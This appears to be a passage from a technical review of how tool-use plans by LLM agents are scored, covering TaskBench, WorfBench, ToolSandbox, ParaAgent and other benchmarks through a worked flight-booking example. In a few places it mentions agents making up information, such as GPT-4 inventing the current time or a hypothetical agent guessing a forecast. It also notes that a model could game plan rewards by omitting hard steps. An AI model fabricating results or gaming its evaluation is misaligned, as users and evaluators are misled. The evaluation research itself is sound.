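The daily-life graph has 40 tools and 1,560 arrows. Since 40 × 39 = 1,560, every tool has an arrow to every other tool, so the graph allows any order. The model can only work out which arrows the program sampled from the wording of the request.

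A request for a chain of tools can give their order with words such as "then" and "finally". A branching plan is harder to describe this way, which may be why GPT-4's edge F1 was 83.47 on chains but 42.01 on branching graphs, although it found nearly all the right tools in both. The low score on branching graphs is only weak evidence that GPT-4 misunderstood dependencies, because the tools did not depend on one another.

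This result barely shows in the overall score of 80.53. That score is so close to the score for chains that branching graphs can have received only about 7% of the weight, even though they made up 44% of the daily-life samples before filtering.

Edge F1 also depended heavily on the number of examples in the prompt. In a separate experiment with the daily-life tools, GPT-4's node F1 was between 97 and 98 with zero, one or two examples, but its edge F1 rose from 34.52 with none to 52.49 with two. For text-davinci-003, an older model, edge F1 rose from 50.75 to 72.37. The examples probably taught the models how TaskBench draws its arrows, since there was little else about order to learn.

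### Agreement with human ratings

Shen and colleagues report that TaskBench agrees closely with human evaluation. They use two measures of how similar two rankings are, Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ, which both equal 1 when the rankings are identical. The averages in the text match those in the paper's table:

| | Hugging Face | Multimedia | Daily life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
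| Spearman's ρ | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

But two of the three pairs of values are impossible unless some models tied. Without ties, a τ of 0.83 requires a ρ of at least 0.74, and a τ of 0.89 requires a ρ of at least 0.83. The explanation may be that the table reports the proportion of aligned pairs, which is how its caption describes τ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the table gives only the first share, the true values of τ are 0.78, 0.66 and 0.88, averaging 0.77. These are compatible with the values of ρ and still fairly high.

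A more important limitation is that these are rankings of models, not plans. The main results for the Hugging Face tools include models with node F1 scores from 48 to 82, and even a crude measure can put models that far apart in roughly the right order. So the correlations don't show that the better of two plans for the same request gets the higher score.

### A bad plan with a better score

The flight task shows how the worse plan can get the higher score. The reference graph has three arrows: A → B (the conversion needs the price), B → D and C → D (the email needs the converted price and the weather).

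Suppose a model plans the chain A → B → C → D. Two of its three arrows are in the reference, so precision and recall are both 2 / 3 and edge F1 is 0.67. The order is valid, and the only fault is the unnecessary arrow B → C, which makes the weather search wait for the conversion.

Another model plans only A → B and C → D. Both arrows are in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 2 / 3, and

edge F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80

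This plan doesn't require the conversion to come before the email. An agent could follow it in the order CDAB and send the email before looking for a flight.

The next table adds a few more plans. They all use the right four tools, so their node F1 is 1.

| Plan | Edge F1 | Orders it allows | How many are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | 1.00 | 3 | 3 |
| The reference plus A → D | 0.86 | 3 | 3 |
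| A → B and C → D only | 0.80 | 6 | 3 |
| A → B → C → D | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| A → B → D → C | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| A → C → B → D | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The fifth plan always emails the summary before checking the weather, yet it scores twice as high as the sixth, which works. Edge F1 measures how closely a plan resembles the reference, not whether an agent can execute it. It counts a missing arrow and an extra one as similar errors, although the first can make the task fail and the second often only slows it down. Testing whether each call comes after the calls it depends on would distinguish these cases.

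### Matching sequences and subgraphs

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a list of tool calls instead of a graph. A sentence-similarity model pairs the predicted calls with those in a stored solution, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly. The plan score depends on the longest sequence that the two lists share, as does the sequence score calculated earlier for the flight task.

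Answering in plain text, GPT-4 scored 88.9 and GPT-3.5 scored 86.6 on T-Eval's 553 planning tests. Some smaller models scored far lower when they had to use JSON, a strict data format. Llama2-7B's score fell from 47.0 to 9.1, so a low plan score can reflect trouble with the format more than with planning. T-Eval also compares each plan with only one order, so it would penalise an agent that checked the weather before converting the price.

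WorfBench avoids this particular problem. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, describe its 2,146 test tasks, which include tool calls, reasoning problems, household tasks in a simulated environment and how-to questions. The model writes its sub-tasks in ordinary language and draws arrows between them. As in T-Eval, a similarity model pairs the sub-tasks with those in the reference, but only if their similarity is at least 0.6. WorfBench then calculates two scores:

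- For the chain score, a program lists up to 20 valid orders of the reference graph and finds the one that shares the longest sequence with the model's list. Dividing the length of this sequence by the number of predicted steps gives precision, and dividing it by the number of reference steps gives recall. The score is their F1.
- For the graph score, the program finds the largest set of matched steps that have exactly the same arrows among them in both graphs. It calculates F1 from the size of this set in the same way.

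These rules give quite different results for the flight task. The table assumes that the model draws each plan as a simple chain and that all the steps match. It leaves out the start and end markers that WorfBench adds to each graph.

| Plan | Valid? | Edge F1 | Longest sequence, compared with ABCD only | WorfBench chain score | WorfBench graph score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
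| CABD | Yes | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ACBD | Yes | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ABDC | No | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BACD | No | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Only the chain score separates the valid plans from the invalid ones. It can still be wrong on larger tasks, because five independent steps have 120 valid orders and the program lists at most 20 of them. The graph score does no better than edge F1 here, since it gives 0.75 both to a plan that works and to one that sends the email too early.

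GPT-4 averaged 67.32 on the chain score and 52.47 on the graph score. Qiao and colleagues found similar gaps in every model and concluded that planning a graph is harder than planning a sequence. The gaps may also arise because the graph score is stricter. A model that lists the right steps in a valid order but joins them in a chain gets full marks on the chain score and loses marks on the graph score.

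GPT-4 also wrote most of the reference plans, with access to the correct solutions, which may explain part of its low score. A model can also lose marks by dividing a task differently from the reference. Qiao and colleagues list overly coarse steps among the typical errors in GPT-4's lowest-scoring plans.

Results from training on WorfBench's own examples support the idea that models partly learn the reference's style. Training raised the graph score of Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, from 43.69 to 70.38 on the kinds of task it had trained on, far above GPT-4's score. On database tasks it hadn't trained on, its score rose from 39.72 to 48.72, still below GPT-4's 54.36. The model evidently learned something that carried over, but much of the gain may have come from learning how this benchmark splits up tasks.

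### Averaging steps and arrows

Gabriel, Ahmad and Jeyakumar (2024), in *Advancing Agentic Systems*, combine both parts of a plan in one number, the Structural Similarity Index:

SSI = (node label similarity + edge F1) / 2

To get the first term, a program finds the most similar predicted step for each reference step, then averages these similarities. If all the steps match perfectly, a plan for the flight task with only the arrows A → B and C → D scores (1 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.90, and the valid chain ABCD scores 0.83. The reversed chain DCBA, which emails the summary first, has no correct arrows but scores 0.50.

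The similarity term also doesn't penalise extra steps, because it uses only the best match for each reference step. An agent could add a hotel booking without lowering this term, and edge F1 wouldn't change either if no arrow led to or from the booking.

Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the index is sensitive to how the model words its steps, and that weighting steps and arrows equally may be wrong when dependencies matter more. They found that the index correlated moderately with the quality of the final answer.

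### Automatic graphs and newer results

TaskBench needed a hand-made tool graph for each collection. *UniToolBench* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build the graph. For each pair of tools, the researchers ask the model whether there should be an arrow from one to the other, and keep the arrow if the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold. A search program then samples the plans, favouring high-probability arrows.

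They tested the method on TaskBench's three collections:

| Tools | Precision | Recall | Precision if every pair had an arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Multimedia | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Daily life | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last column, calculated from the sizes of the graphs, puts the results in perspective. The method did much better than this baseline on the first two collections. Its nearly perfect result on the third means almost nothing, because a program that joined every tool to every other would have perfect precision and recall. (The threshold there was a probability of only 0.02, so the method accepted nearly everything.)

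The full UniToolBench graph has 197 tools and 13,137 arrows, about a third of all possible ones. On tasks built from this graph, GPT-4.1 had a node F1 of 71.99 and DeepSeek-V3 had 71.42. GPT-4.1 scored 99.56 on the daily-life tools, so choosing from a larger and more varied set was evidently harder. But Guo, Zhang and colleagues report edit distance rather than edge F1, so we can't tell much from their results about whether the models understood branching dependencies.

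In *DiG-Plan*, Li and Zhang (2026) show that a model can easily get credit for edge recall, the share of the reference arrows it finds, without drawing any arrows. They tested small open models on 501 requests for TaskBench's Hugging Face tools, with equal numbers of single-tool, chain and branching requests. A single-tool request has no reference arrows, so a model gets full marks on it for drawing none.

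In Li and Zhang's main comparison, a model called Dream, working alone, had the highest edge recall, 0.335. It scored 0.994 on single-tool requests, 0.006 on chains and 0.004 on branching graphs, and its node F1 was 0.128. A program that never predicted an edge would have scored 0.333 for edge recall. When Dream chose the tools and a second model predicted the edges, node F1 rose to 0.729 but edge recall fell to 0.268. Li and Zhang point out that the single-tool requests caused this result, and they focus their further analyses on chains and branching graphs.

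They also define a separate check for what they call executability. For a branching plan, every arrow must join two tools in the plan, no tool may stand alone, and at least one tool must have no arrow leaving it. The two-arrow flight plan meets all these conditions. The check can reject a badly formed graph, but it can't detect that the email depends on the converted price.

### More than one correct plan

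Li and Zhang note that a request may have several valid plans, although TaskBench compares each answer with only one. Valid plans can differ in their steps as well as their order. If the flight tool can quote prices in kroner, for example, a model could skip the conversion and plan only A → D and C → D, which is simpler than the reference and works just as well. Its node F1 would be 0.86. Only one of its two arrows is in the reference, so precision is 1 / 2, recall is 1 / 3 and edge F1 is 0.40, half the score of the plan that might email too early.

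A benchmark could store several references and use the best match. This answer would score 1 if the kroner plan were a second reference. WorfBench does this in a limited way by listing the valid orders of a graph, but all those orders contain the same steps. People or models would have to write the alternatives that use different tools or divide the task differently, and they would probably miss some.

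More references also give bad plans more chances to match. The reversed order DCBA has a sequence score of 0.25 against ABCD, but it shares the sequence CB with ACBD, so adding the other valid orders doubles its score to 0.50. The valid plans still score higher, but partial scores aren't comparable between a task with one reference and a task with twenty.

A judge model can accept plans that nobody wrote down, depending on its instructions. In the 2026 study *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, the judge still compares each plan with a "best possible plan". Its completeness rule makes one exception, which applies when the best plan sends the same query to two different tools. A plan may then leave out both steps without penalty, but not just one of them.

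*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses a more flexible rubric that gives a step full marks if it is correct and reasonable, even if a more efficient step exists. But the rubric lists different, equally valid search terms as an example of a step that earns 0.8 and counts as incorrect.

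## Checking that calls run in a valid order

Edge F1 gives a higher score to a flight plan that might email the summary too early than to one that always works. Researchers can instead test the dependencies directly by checking that every step comes after the steps it needs. They can run this test on a plan before the agent acts, or on the trace of a finished run. Either way, they need a dependency graph, and errors in the graph cause errors in the test's results.

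### Counting precedences in a plan

A precedence is a pair of steps in which one must come before the other. A plan is consistent with a dependency graph if the plan's arrows contain no cycle and together imply every precedence in the graph. A plan with a cycle can't be run, because if B waits for D and D waits for B, neither can start. To find cycles, a program repeatedly removes every step that isn't waiting for another remaining step. If steps remain and all of them are waiting, the plan contains a cycle.

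The flight task has three direct precedences, A-B, B-D and C-D, and an indirect one, A-D, which follows from A-B and B-D. A program scores a plan by listing all the precedences the plan implies and comparing them with these four. Recall is the share of the required precedences that the plan keeps. Precision is the share of the plan's precedences that the task requires.

The chain A → B → C → D implies all four required precedences and two unnecessary ones, A before C and B before C, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 4 / 6 = 0.67. The plan with only A → B and C → D implies two precedences, both required, so its precision is 1 but its recall is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

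| Plan | Edge F1 | Recall | Precision | Valid orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | 1.00 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3 of 3 |
| The reference plus A → D | 0.86 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3 of 3 |
| A → B → C → D | 0.67 | 4/4 | 4/6 | 1 of 1 |
| A → C → B → D | 0.33 | 4/4 | 4/6 | 1 of 1 |
| A → B and C → D only | 0.80 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 3 of 6 |
| A → B → D → C | 0.67 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 0 of 1 |

A recall of 1 means that every order the plan allows is valid. If the plan lacks even one required precedence, an agent could follow it and still run those two steps in the wrong order. Values below 1 are hard to interpret because a plan with higher recall can fail more often. The last plan in the table keeps more precedences than the one above it but always fails, while the one above works in half of the orders it allows.

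Precision falls when a plan makes steps wait unnecessarily. The chain takes four rounds of calls, while the reference takes three because A and C can run together. But precision is only a rough guide to delay. Adding A → C to the reference lowers precision to 4 / 5 without adding a round, since the weather search can run alongside the conversion. The number of rounds is a better measure of speed.

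### Checking a trace

In a valid trace, each call starts after the calls it needs have succeeded. A program can check this as follows:

1. Match each call to a step in the graph, using its arguments as well as the tool's name.
2. Start with an empty list of completed steps.
3. Go through the trace in order of time. When a call starts, record a violation if it needs a step that isn't yet on the list.
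4. When a call succeeds, add its step to the list, unless the call was itself a violation.
5. At the end, report any required steps that aren't on the list.

If an agent sends A and B in the same response, B is a violation, because the model wrote B's arguments before A returned a price. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in training an agent to make calls in parallel. *FunReason-MT Technical Report* (2025), which describes a way of generating training data, uses a simpler rule, under which a tool can be called once all its prerequisites have been called. Taken literally, this would allow the conversion even if the flight search had failed.

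Skipped steps need a score of their own. If the agent emails the summary without checking the weather, step 3 catches the error because D needs C. But an agent that searches for a flight and then stops has violated nothing, and neither has one that makes no calls at all. He, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cutscene Agent*, report order and completeness separately for agents that build animated scenes for video games. An agent has to add a character before animating it, for example, and each line of dialogue needs speech, an audio track and facial animation. Their order score is one minus the share of applicable arrows that the trace violates. These are the averages over 65 scenarios for four of the eight models, tested in March 2026:

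| Model | Order respected | Essential operations performed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 99.2% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 76.1% | 56.6% |

MiniMax M2.5 almost never broke the order but left out about one operation in eleven. A model can respect a high share of the dependency arrows and still break the order often. A scene takes 10 to 60 calls, and if 40 arrows applied to each scene, GPT-5.4's score would mean an average of 0.6 violations per scene.

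Retries are easy to handle when a call fails for a reason unrelated to call order. If a flight search times out and the second attempt works, the conversion only has to come after the second attempt. Scoring is less obvious when an agent calls a tool too early, gets an error, runs the missing step and tries again. In an example from *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025), an agent tries to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. After getting an error, it turns the service on and resends the message. The procedure above counts the first attempt as a violation, while a more lenient check would look only at the calls that succeeded.

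The lenient check seems fairer when the agent had no other way to learn about the dependency and the failed call did no harm. The strict check makes more sense for payments or emails, where an early call may succeed. Reporting both would show how often an agent recovers from its mistakes.

Repeated calls to the same tool need separate nodes. Badmus and Pandey (2026), in *PowerDAG*, test agents that analyse electricity networks, where one tool may run, then another, then the first again. This ordinary sequence would look like a cycle if the graph had one node per tool instead of one per call. The check also has to include arguments, because tool names alone don't distinguish repeated calls. If a user wants to compare fares from Oslo and Bergen, the conversion of the Bergen fare has to follow the Bergen search, but a check that used only tool names would accept it after the Oslo search.

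A success message isn't always reliable either. Badmus and Pandey describe a solver that runs on outdated data if the agent doesn't update the network first, and still reports success. Step 4 therefore leaves out calls that were themselves violations. Otherwise, an email based on a made-up conversion could appear to meet its prerequisites.

### Hard and soft dependencies

A check should enforce only the orderings that a task really requires. Yue and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dependency:

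- In a value dependency, the later tool has a required argument that only the earlier tool can supply. A recipe tool may need a cocktail's ID, which comes from a tool that lists cocktails.
- In a state dependency, the later tool needs something that the earlier one created or changed. An agent has to create a document before it can add a table to it.
- In a soft dependency, the tools often run in this order, but the agent could call the later one from the user's request alone.

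Value and state dependencies are hard constraints, so breaking one is an error. Two weather tools that both take a location from the user don't depend on each other, even though their inputs match.

Yue and colleagues used these definitions to build a graph of 50,011 tools. They shortlisted pairs with compatible inputs, outputs and descriptions. Three models then voted on each pair, and GPT-5.1 broke ties. The graph has 147,503 accepted arrows, 43,087 hard and 104,416 soft. A check that treated every arrow as hard would enforce more than twice as many optional orderings as necessary ones.

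The graph has arrows in both directions for 5,258 pairs of tools. This is not a problem if at least one of the two arrows is soft. If both are hard, no order can satisfy them, so any plan that uses both tools will fail the check.

A bigger limitation is that the graph describes tools in general, while dependencies often apply only to a particular task. A currency converter usually takes an amount from the user, so a judge following these definitions would probably not draw a hard arrow from a flight search to the converter. An email tool can send any text, so it doesn't need a weather tool either. The general graph might contain none of the three arrows in the flight task, in which case a plan that sent the email first would pass. Drawing a graph for each task can avoid this, but it takes much more work.

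Yue and colleagues use the graph to reward a small model, Qwen3-4B, during training. The model earns credit for declaring the hard dependencies between its chosen tools, for planning an order that respects them, and for running each tool successfully after its prerequisites have succeeded. Without this reward, its success rate fell from 49.7% to 44.6% on ToolBench and from 24% to 18% on API-Bank, a drop of only three tasks because the API-Bank test has 50. The model also took slightly fewer turns without the reward. Yue and colleagues suggest that it may have been calling tools before their inputs were ready. A count of such calls could have confirmed this.

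### Where the arrows come from

The easiest way to build a graph is to match inputs to outputs. TaskBench does this for two of its three collections, using types such as text and image. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) matches field names instead, so a tool that returns a latitude can supply one that requires a latitude. Both methods can add false arrows and miss real ones. If the flight search returns a date and the weather tool takes a date, a program may draw A → C, even though the user has already given the date. It may also miss A → B if one tool calls the value "price" and the other calls it "amount".

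Tracing values through a finished run gives more direct evidence. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a program draws an arrow between two calls when an argument in the later call matches something in the earlier call's result. It ignores values shorter than three characters and common words such as status labels, and a model then checks whether the remaining matches make sense. The filter removes many coincidences, but it can also remove real dependencies, such as one that passes a fare of 95, which is only two characters long. Tracing also misses values that the agent has rounded or reworded, and it can't find a state dependency in which no value passes between the calls. A trace shows where the agent got a value but not whether it could have got it elsewhere.

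People can draw graphs that take the task into account. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the scenarios and another played the agent to test them. But experts may record the order they are used to instead of the order the task needs. Badmus and Pandey derive candidate rules from repeated patterns in expert workflows, then have an expert check them against the documentation, because a habit shared by all the experts would otherwise become a rule.

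Models can cover far more tools, but they make the same mistake if their instructions lead them to it. The prompt in *EnvFactory* (2026) asks a model to add missing arrows based partly on whether a sensible user would naturally run one tool after the other. For example, many people check the weather after choosing a flight, but the weather search doesn't need the flight. In *AgentSkiller* (2026), a program rejects model-drawn graphs that contain cycles or tools that can't be reached from the starting point, which is usually a login. A graph can easily pass these checks and still contain a wrong arrow.

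Another check is to run the reference plan, as AgentAbstain does to confirm that its feasible tasks can be completed. This may reveal a missing arrow, if a call fails because its input isn't there yet, but it won't reveal a needless one, because the plan still works.

### Order checks in current benchmarks

ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes settings or data on a simulated phone. For each scenario, experts define milestones, which are events that have to happen, and arrange them in a dependency graph. In the text-message example, the agent has to turn on cellular service and look up the contact, in either order, before it sends the message. A program tries every way of matching milestones to conversation turns that follows the graph's order, and the score is the highest average similarity among those matchings.

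This method accepts unexpected routes and retries, but averaging the milestone scores gives partial credit for calls made in an invalid order. Suppose the four steps of the flight task are milestones, and each one matches either fully or not at all. An agent that emails the summary before converting the price could still score 0.75, because the program can match every milestone except the conversion.

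ToolSandbox can also set the score to zero if a forbidden event occurs. Lu and colleagues use this mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one scenario, the agent can't find out the current time, so it should never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored zero. A benchmark could also forbid an early email, which would remove the partial credit.

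Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) say in the introduction to *MCP-Bench* that they check dependency order with rules, but their method section defines only three rule-based scores: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments fit the required format, and whether the call runs. A judge model, o4-mini, assesses order instead by rating the agent's "dependency awareness" from 1 to 10. Its input includes a summary of the trace and an analysis of the task's dependencies that a model wrote when generating the task. The researchers average five ratings and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

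Of the 20 models, GPT-5 scored highest (0.649) and Llama-3.1-8B lowest (0.221). The paper's discussion gives GPT-5's score as 0.76, which doesn't match its tables. These scores may rank the models sensibly, but 0.649 doesn't mean that GPT-5 respected 65% of the dependencies. A judge that reads a summary could also miss a call that started slightly too early.

PowerDAG comes closer to a true order check. To pass one of its 150 test tasks, an agent has to make all the calls in an expert's workflow, with compatible arguments and in a valid order. The agent may make extra calls that only read data, but not ones that change something. With GPT-5.5, Badmus and Pandey's agent passed 98.0% of the tasks but reproduced the expert's sequence in only 47.3%. Harmless reordering doesn't count as a mismatch, so extra reads probably account for most of the difference.

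The agent has a supervisor, a program that blocks any call whose prerequisites haven't run. Adding the supervisor to a GPT-5.5 agent that had no worked examples raised the pass rate from 77.3% to 96.0%. Part of this gain follows from the scoring, since a pass requires a valid order and a blocked call never enters the executed workflow. In the full system, the supervisor blocked an average of 6.6 calls per run across all ten models.

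### Raven's comparison of orders

EverMind AI's *Raven* (2026) tests planning before anything runs. The system has to divide each of the benchmark's 140 requests among up to four specialist agents, which handle research, coding, content and long-running jobs. Before comparing the resulting graph with a reference, a program removes arrows that longer paths already imply, so adding A → D to the flight plan would no longer lower edge F1.

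The benchmark also reports partial order accuracy. For every pair of specialists that appears in both graphs, the program checks which one comes first or whether the two are unordered. The score is the share of pairs with the same result in both graphs, unless the reference allows alternatives.

On the flight task, a slow plan and an unsafe one can get the same score. Of the six pairs of steps, the chain A → B → C → D gets four right but wrongly orders A-C and B-C. The plan with only A → B and C → D also gets four right but wrongly leaves A-D and B-D unordered. Both score 0.67, although the chain always works and the other plan may send the email too early. Reporting recall and precision separately would show the difference.

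With Qwen3.8-27B as its model, Raven had a partial order accuracy of 0.950 and a node F1 of 0.923, compared with a node F1 of 0.776 for the better of two rival systems. The order score covers only the specialists that both graphs include, so it doesn't penalise a missing one. It also involves few decisions, since 66 of the 140 references have only two specialists, and so one pair to order, and 98 references are simple chains. Scoring a program that always used the specialists in the same sequence would help show how difficult the ordering is.

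### Errors that a valid order can hide

An arrow shows that one call needs another, but not which value should pass between them. An agent could search for flights, convert the price of the second-cheapest instead of the cheapest, and send the email, all in a valid order. Shrestha and colleagues have this problem in their planner, which records that a latitude is available but not which city it belongs to. After the agent looks up Paris, the plan would allow a forecast for Nice using the coordinates of Paris. They therefore require each argument to cite its source in the conversation or an earlier result, and a model checks each requested result after the call. They acknowledge that this check comes too late if the call has already changed the wrong thing.

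A precedence check also misses calls that undo earlier ones. In ToolSandbox, looking up a share price requires wifi. If an agent turns wifi on, turns it off again and then looks up the price, the check finds no violation because the required call came first. Badmus and Pandey's supervisor has the same weakness, because it never removes a tool from its list of those that have run.

The solution is to track the current state instead of the history. Shrestha and colleagues give each action a set of facts that it requires, a set that it adds and a set that it deletes. An action is valid if everything it requires is true at that moment, and afterwards

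new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

Turning wifi off removes the fact that wifi is on, so a lookup that needs wifi is no longer valid. Someone has to specify these effects, because they can't be inferred from the input and output formats.

How much it helps to track deleted facts depends on the tools. Shrestha and colleagues tested their system on four benchmarks, and only their model of ToolSandbox includes deleted facts. Their system beat a standard tool-calling agent by up to 28.9 points. A simpler version that used a dependency graph and ignored deletions kept most of the gain, but the full planner did better where actions could undo one another.

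Plans can also change while the agent is working. Suppose the search finds no flights to Rome on 3 May and the user agrees to travel on the next available day. The weather search now needs the new date from the flight search, so the graph needs a new arrow, A → C. A checker using the original graph would still accept a weather search made before the agent knew the new date.

Shrestha and colleagues let the plan grow during the run. For a request about the weather in Paris on Monday and in Nice on Monday and Tuesday, their planner produces one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The model then adds lookups for the second city and the second date, and a program accepts each addition only if the rest of the plan remains valid. The program can't check whether an addition is necessary, so it would also accept a second lookup of Paris.

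Scoring each call against the latest plan could also let an agent score well by writing a plan that leaves out the difficult steps and then following it. ParaAgent therefore rewards the model's plans only if the final answer also earns a positive score. When Yue and colleagues removed this condition, success on ToolBench fell from 49.7% to 40.6%, a larger drop than when they removed the planning reward altogether.

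## Whether better plan scores mean more completed tasks

The argument for scoring plans is that a bad plan makes a task fail and that developers can use a plan score to find the fault. If both are true, developers can fix problems before an agent spends money or sends email. The argument also depends on the agent following its plan.

### Four runs of the flight task

Suppose an agent attempts the flight task four times:

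1. It plans the reference graph and makes its calls in a valid order, but searches for flights on 3 June instead of 3 May. The email gives the wrong price, so the run fails.
2. It plans A → B → D → C, with the email before the weather search. When it starts the email, it notices that it has no forecast, looks up the weather and then sends a correct summary.
3. It plans the reference graph but runs the same flight search twice and also searches for hotels. The summary is correct.
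4. It plans the reference graph but skips the weather search and writes that Rome will be dry. The real forecast happens to agree, so the run passes.

| Run | Edge F1 of the plan | Calls in a valid order? | Tool-set F1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong date | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 | Fails |
| 2. Plan corrected | 0.67 | Yes | 1.00 | Passes |
| 3. Needless calls | 1.00 | Yes | 0.89 | Passes |
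| 4. Weather guessed | 1.00 | No | 0.86 | Passes |

Edge F1, the overlap between planned and reference arrows, gives a perfect score to the run that fails and its lowest score to one that passes. Checking the arguments or the price in the email would catch the wrong date. In the second run, edge F1 detects a real flaw, but the agent repaired it. In the third run, tool-set F1 detects the hotel search but not the repeated flight search, which a count of calls would reveal. The valid-order check catches the guess, but a test of whether the model needed the weather call could miss it because the guess was right.

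Planning aids based on a tool graph can also miss wrong arguments. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) covers two benchmarks and three models, and reports an average success rate of 63.6% for agents without help from the graph. The average was 59.9% when a program advised the agents by estimating which tools would lead towards the goal. That program doesn't distinguish a flight search for 3 May from one for 3 June. The average rose to 71.0% when the adviser was a language model that used the arguments and conversation as well as the graph. The researchers ran each setting only once and didn't test the language model adviser without the graph, so much of the gain may have come from a second model reading the run.

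### Good plans and successful runs

Giving an agent a plan can change how it starts without changing how often it succeeds. *The Default Trap* (2026) compared agents given one of two plans with agents given none, over 1,080 runs. On shop tasks with a model called Luna, the plans shifted the agent's first choice of information by 93.3 percentage points. The agent succeeded in 80.0% of runs without a plan and in 77.8% and 75.6% with the two plans. These percentages would match 36, 35 and 34 successes out of 45 runs each, so the differences could easily be noise.

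Across nine combinations of task domain and model, the plans changed success by −19.4 to +8.3 points. Later decisions and tool use also affected the result. Because the plans differed in which information to seek first, the experiment is weaker evidence about plans that leave out a necessary step.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared the judged quality of plans with success on individual tasks. The correlation was never stronger than 0.181, so plan quality accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's step-by-step sequences received the highest quality score, 2.84, and succeeded 64% of the time, while its search-based plans scored 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time.

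Plans may matter even if the correlation is weak. If most plans received similar marks, the correlation would be low even if a very bad plan nearly always failed. The result also depends on how researchers score the plans. Gabriel and colleagues' structural index, for example, correlated moderately with answer quality.

### Scoring a plan by simulation

*OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) scores plans that divide a task among several agents. The benchmark supplies the dependency graph, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out the dependencies. The model decides which agent does each sub-task and which results the agents pass to one another. A simulator then estimates the quality of the result, the time taken and the number of tokens used, without running the agents. The overall score averages quality, speed and token efficiency.

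Suppose one agent checks the weather and another handles the rest of the flight task, but the plan doesn't pass the forecast to the second agent. The simulator halves the quality of that missing input, from 1 to 0.5. If nothing else goes wrong, the quality of the email is the geometric mean of its two inputs:

√(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

In a real run, the second agent might look up the weather itself and lose nothing, or it might make up a forecast. The benchmark's results depend heavily on the size of this penalty. On tasks with 100 sub-tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans scored 0.247 higher on quality than those of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini, a smaller model. Without the penalty, the gap was 0.011.

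Ren and colleagues compared simulated scores with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The correlation was 0.816, but they tested only six models, and leaving out one at a time moved it between 0.421 and 0.949. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.771 and not statistically significant (p = 0.103). Simulated time and token use determine two thirds of the overall score, but they didn't predict time and token use in real runs.

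As with TaskBench's rankings, even a reliable correlation across models between plan scores and completed tasks would be weak evidence about individual plans. A model that plans well may also carry out its sub-tasks well, which would produce a correlation even if the plans made no difference.

Changing the plan while keeping the model fixed is a better test, and Ren and colleagues did this in two small experiments. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted ten tasks with and without a supplied graph of 500 sub-tasks. It got three right with the graph and two without, and its average score was 3.575 compared with 3.300. A difference of one task in ten is almost no evidence that the graph helped. Graphs of this size also contained considerable redundancy, according to automatic checks and judge models.

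In the other experiment, which used 20 tasks, the researchers used the simulator to look for one extra transfer of information that would improve each plan, then reran the tasks with those transfers added. The average score in real runs rose from 3.754 to 4.150 out of 5. This is more direct evidence that repairing a plan can improve results, though a judge model gave the scores. Ren and colleagues compared the repaired plans only with the originals, so transfers chosen at random might have helped too. The simulator also predicted a far larger improvement in quality, from 0.15 to 0.51.

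### Planning everything first or one step at a time

A flawed plan needn't cause failure if the agent can revise it. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared two kinds of agent on about 3,000 questions that required databases or Wikipedia searches. One wrote a complete plan first and replanned only when a tool call failed. The other chose each call after reading the previous result. The researchers tested four models and ran every question three times.

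Complete plans and step-by-step planning scored within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In the other three, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher with complete plans on two database sets, and Qwen3-235B scored 10 points higher with step-by-step planning on the Wikipedia questions. Complete plans typically used a third to a half as many input tokens.

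Otani and colleagues also measured the depth and breadth of each question's dependency graph. Depth is the number of calls in the longest chain, and breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth. The flight task has a depth of 3 (A → B → D) and a breadth of 4 / 3 = 1.33. Greater depth and breadth generally lowered success under both methods. For GPT-4.1 mini with complete plans on one database set, each standard deviation of extra depth nearly halved the odds of a correct answer.

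Step-by-step planning didn't generally handle complex graphs better. The researchers tested 24 interactions between planning method and graph depth or breadth, and 17 were not statistically significant. In six of the other seven, the step-by-step agent's success fell faster as the graph grew.

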